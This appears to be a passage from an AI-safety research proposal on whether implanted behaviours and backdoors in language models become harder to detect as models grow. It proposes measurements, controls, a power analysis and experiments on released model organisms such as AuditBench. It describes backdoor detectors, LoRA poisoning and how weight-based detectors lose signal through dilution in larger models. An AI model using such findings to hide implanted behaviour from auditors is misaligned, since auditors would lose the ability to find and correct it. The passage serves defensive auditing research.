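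The second measurement is the shift in standard deviations, ε = ‖δ‖/σ, where σ is the spread of the reference model's activations along the direction of δ. The two measurements can change differently with model size. Suppose a small model has activations of length 100 and a spread of 4 along that direction, and the implant shifts them by 2. If a larger model has activations of length 200 but the same spread and shift, s falls from 2% to 1% while ε stays at 0.5.

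The next two measurements are the auditor's success rates with and without a reference model. Researchers should score finding the topic separately from finding the details.

Finally, researchers should measure how many labels a probe needs to reach a given error, say 0.3. The cake organism is poorly suited to this because a probe could distinguish 450°F from 350°F just by detecting the number. A better implant would assign false oven temperatures at random to 2,000 dishes, so each temperature is right for some dishes and wrong for others. Researchers would train the probe on some dishes and test it on the rest. On the reference model, which never learned these temperatures, the same probe should do no better than chance.

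### Controls for the kind of content

The same dishes can provide a natural concept for comparison, such as whether a dish contains egg. A model learns this in pretraining, and a probe for it can use the same names and the same number of labels. If egg content is easier to read in larger models but the false temperatures are not, then the general improvement doesn't extend to implanted content.

Implanting content with no close counterpart in pretraining would test whether larger models make implants easier to find only because they already have better concepts for them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. But only the name is new, because pretraining already covers desserts and advertising. A stricter test would invent a property, "glorn", and train the model to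 apply it to a random half of a set of dishes.

Researchers also need clean models at every size, fine-tuned in the same way on documents without false facts, to measure how often a tool raises a false alarm. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every model's weight change to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run.

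Clean models are even more important because tools that examine weights have shown signs of dilution. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that one such detector became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. The suggested reason is that a backdoor can be spread across many small changes in a large network, while a small network needs bigger changes that are easier to detect. But the detector is a classifier, and it performed worst when it had few example models to learn from. Larger networks give it more weights to consider, so the drop in accuracy may be partly due to the difficulty of training the detector.

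*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar loss between the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models. In the larger model, the adapter's random starting values affected the weight statistics more than the number of poisoned examples did. A detector based on the model's behaviour still worked on the larger model with thresholds set on the smaller one. The paper suggests comparing each suspect with clean models of the same size trained from several seeds, which might recover the lost signal.

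Neither result shows that activations become less informative. Running a weight-based detector on the same 832 organisms would show whether an implant can become harder to detect in the weights while remaining easy to detect in the activations.

### What each outcome would look like

The table gives the expected change in each measurement as models grow, with expression held equal.

| Measurement | Dilution | Cleaner representations | Shrinking share, constant detectability | Natural concepts improve, implants do not |
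|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift relative to activation length | Falls | No clear prediction | Falls | No clear prediction |
| Shift in standard deviations | Falls | Rises | Constant | Constant |
| Success with a reference model | Falls, but slowly if texts are plentiful | Rises | Constant | Constant |
| Success without a reference model | Falls | Rises | Constant | Constant |
| Labels needed for the false temperatures | More | Fewer | About the same | About the same |
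| Labels needed for the natural concept | No clear prediction | Fewer | No clear prediction | Fewer |
| Labels needed for the invented property | More | Fewer, unless only familiar concepts benefit | About the same | About the same |

The last two outcomes could occur together, since one concerns the size of the shift and the other compares implants with natural concepts. If, in larger models, a probe needed fewer labels but the auditor without a reference model succeeded less often, each expectation would be right for a different auditor.

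### How many behaviours the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a 10-point difference in audit success between two sizes. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. If success varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of σ = 15 points, and they use different behaviours at each size, the number needed per size is

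n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / 10² ≈ 35.3,

or 36 behaviours. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Using the same behaviours at both sizes greatly reduces the number needed, because a behaviour that is easy to find in one model is probably easy to find in the other. If the success rates at the two sizes have a correlation of ρ, the formula is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.8 it gives 7.1, so 8 behaviours are enough. The formula assumes that σ is known and that the differences are normally distributed. A t-test, which estimates the spread from the data, needs about 10 behaviours.

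Both assumed values are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Standard deviation between behaviours | Different behaviours at each size | Same behaviours, correlation 0.5 | Same behaviours, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 36 | 18 | 8 |
| 20 points | 63 | 32 | 13 |
| 30 points | 142 | 71 | 29 |

A standard deviation of 15 points may be too low. With chat alone, the AuditBench investigator's success rates spanned at least 67 points, from 27% for deference to mistaken users to 94% for concern about animal welfare. With a standard deviation of 15, the expected range across 14 behaviours is about 50 points.

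The calculation also assumes that researchers know each behaviour's success rate exactly. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per organism and tool, so their estimate of a true 50% rate would have a standard error of 12.5 points. With only one organism per behaviour at each size, that noise would raise the requirement from 8 behaviours to 32. With four organisms instead, each behaviour gets 64 audits and the standard error falls to 6.25 points. The requirement is then 14 behaviours by the simple formula and 16 by a t-test, which is why the design above has 16 behaviours with four organisms each. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the same design can still detect a difference of about 12 points.

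Fitting a trend through all seven sizes would lower these requirements by up to a third, assuming evenly spaced sizes and equal correlations between them. The intermediate sizes would mainly help by reducing the risk of relying on two sizes that misrepresent the overall trend, since differences between neighbouring Qwen2.5 models sometimes ran against that trend in Wu and Wei's data.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that size has no effect. To conclude that detectability is constant, researchers would have to rule out a change of 10 points in either direction. With 16 behaviours and the original assumptions, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so an observed difference of less than about 4 points would rule out a change that large. Researchers should also test the tools on a mid-sized model first and avoid any that succeed almost always or almost never, since success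 rates near 0% or 100% could hide a trend.

### What researchers could run on released models

None of the experiments in the table appears to have been published yet, but several research groups have published models or data that would save much of the work of running them.

| Release | What is public | Possible experiment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Organisms on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, with training data and the investigator | Audit the 14B organisms | Two model families and unequal expression |
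| Introspection adapters | Adapters, organisms and datasets | Compare activations at 0.6B, 4B and 14B | Smaller organisms may be missing from the release |
| *The Model Organism Lottery* | 61 organisms at about 1B, 96 students, training data and code | Repeat the training methods on larger OLMo 2 models | Expression has to be matched again at each size |
| *How to train your model organism* | Medical-bias organisms on Llama 3.1 8B, with data and code | Retrain on smaller and larger Llama models | Small models may lack the medical knowledge |

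Auditing AuditBench's 14-billion-parameter organisms would be quickest, because the investigator already exists. Researchers would have to omit or replace AuditBench's sparse autoencoder, which was made for Llama 3.3 70B. Seven of these organisms have passed Kane and colleagues' expression check, which covered only organisms trained on conversations and then with KTO. With seven behaviours and 16 audits each, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. Using all 14 behaviours and all four training recipes would lower that threshold to between 10 and 11 points, but would include organisms that barely show their behaviour. Either way, a difference might come from the model family rather than model size.

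The introspection-adapter organisms with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters offer a better comparison because all three sizes are Qwen3 models. Shenoy and colleagues list about 500 behaviours in the five categories they used to compare sizes. If organisms for most of these behaviours exist at all three sizes, researchers could keep only those with similar expression rates and still have far more than the 36 they need. They could then apply Diff Mining or average activation differences, neither of which relies on an organism's description of itself.

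Shenoy and colleagues say they released their models, but not which sizes. If the smaller ones are missing, researchers could retrain them from the published datasets. Using the same conversations at every size would be best, because the original method usually has each model generate its own examples.

Szablewski and colleagues call for repeating their study at larger scales. OLMo 2 suits this well because its training data are public, so researchers could put an implant into the ordinary chat training at each size. They should first remove duplicates from HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied most of the unrelated conversations. Szablewski and colleagues discovered only after their experiments that it contained many repeated examples.

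Researchers could also test sizes between the two Qwen3 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Implanting the same five facts in models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters would give five sizes in one family. Five facts are too few for a firm conclusion about audit success, but enough to show whether the activation shift changes steadily with size.

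### What open-weight models cannot settle

Even a clear trend up to 72 billion parameters might not continue in the largest commercial models. When Wu and Wei fitted their laws to smaller models, they predicted the probe error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, but the jump in size to a frontier model may be much larger. In the insecure-code results, models with more than 200 billion parameters produced most of the correlation with size, so an experiment that stopped at 72 billion would probably have missed it. Larger open-weight models exist, but most use a mixture-of-experts design and don't belong to a series with many sizes.

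A developer could run the experiment on its own models and use the results to interpret real audits. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how to correct an audit with a known detection rate, by dividing the number of failures found by that rate. An audit that finds 10 failures implies a total of about 20 if it detects half of them, or 40 if it detects a quarter. If the detection rate falls as models grow, the audited results can stay flat while the models' true alignment gets steadily worse.

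Reinforcement learning is another gap, because researchers could use it to implant a behaviour at every size but could not easily reproduce the long and varied training of a commercial model. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned at other stages of training to leave different signs, which would be harder to detect if the behaviour arose early. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left few or no readable traces. A narrow implant might therefore become easier to find in larger models even if a habit acquired gradually during reinforcement learning did not.

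Content that nobody implanted is even harder to study, because researchers don't know the right answer in advance. They can partly get around this by studying behaviours that others have already discovered. For example, Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct do not. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on examples of distress. Training 15% to 25% of an adapter was enough for Gemma to reach the level it reached with the whole adapter, but it was not enough for the other two models to do the same.

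Running the same test on smaller Gemma models might show whether such a tendency becomes easier to detect as models get larger. Researchers would first have to establish which of those models have the tendency, and they could do so only for tendencies that an earlier search had brought out.
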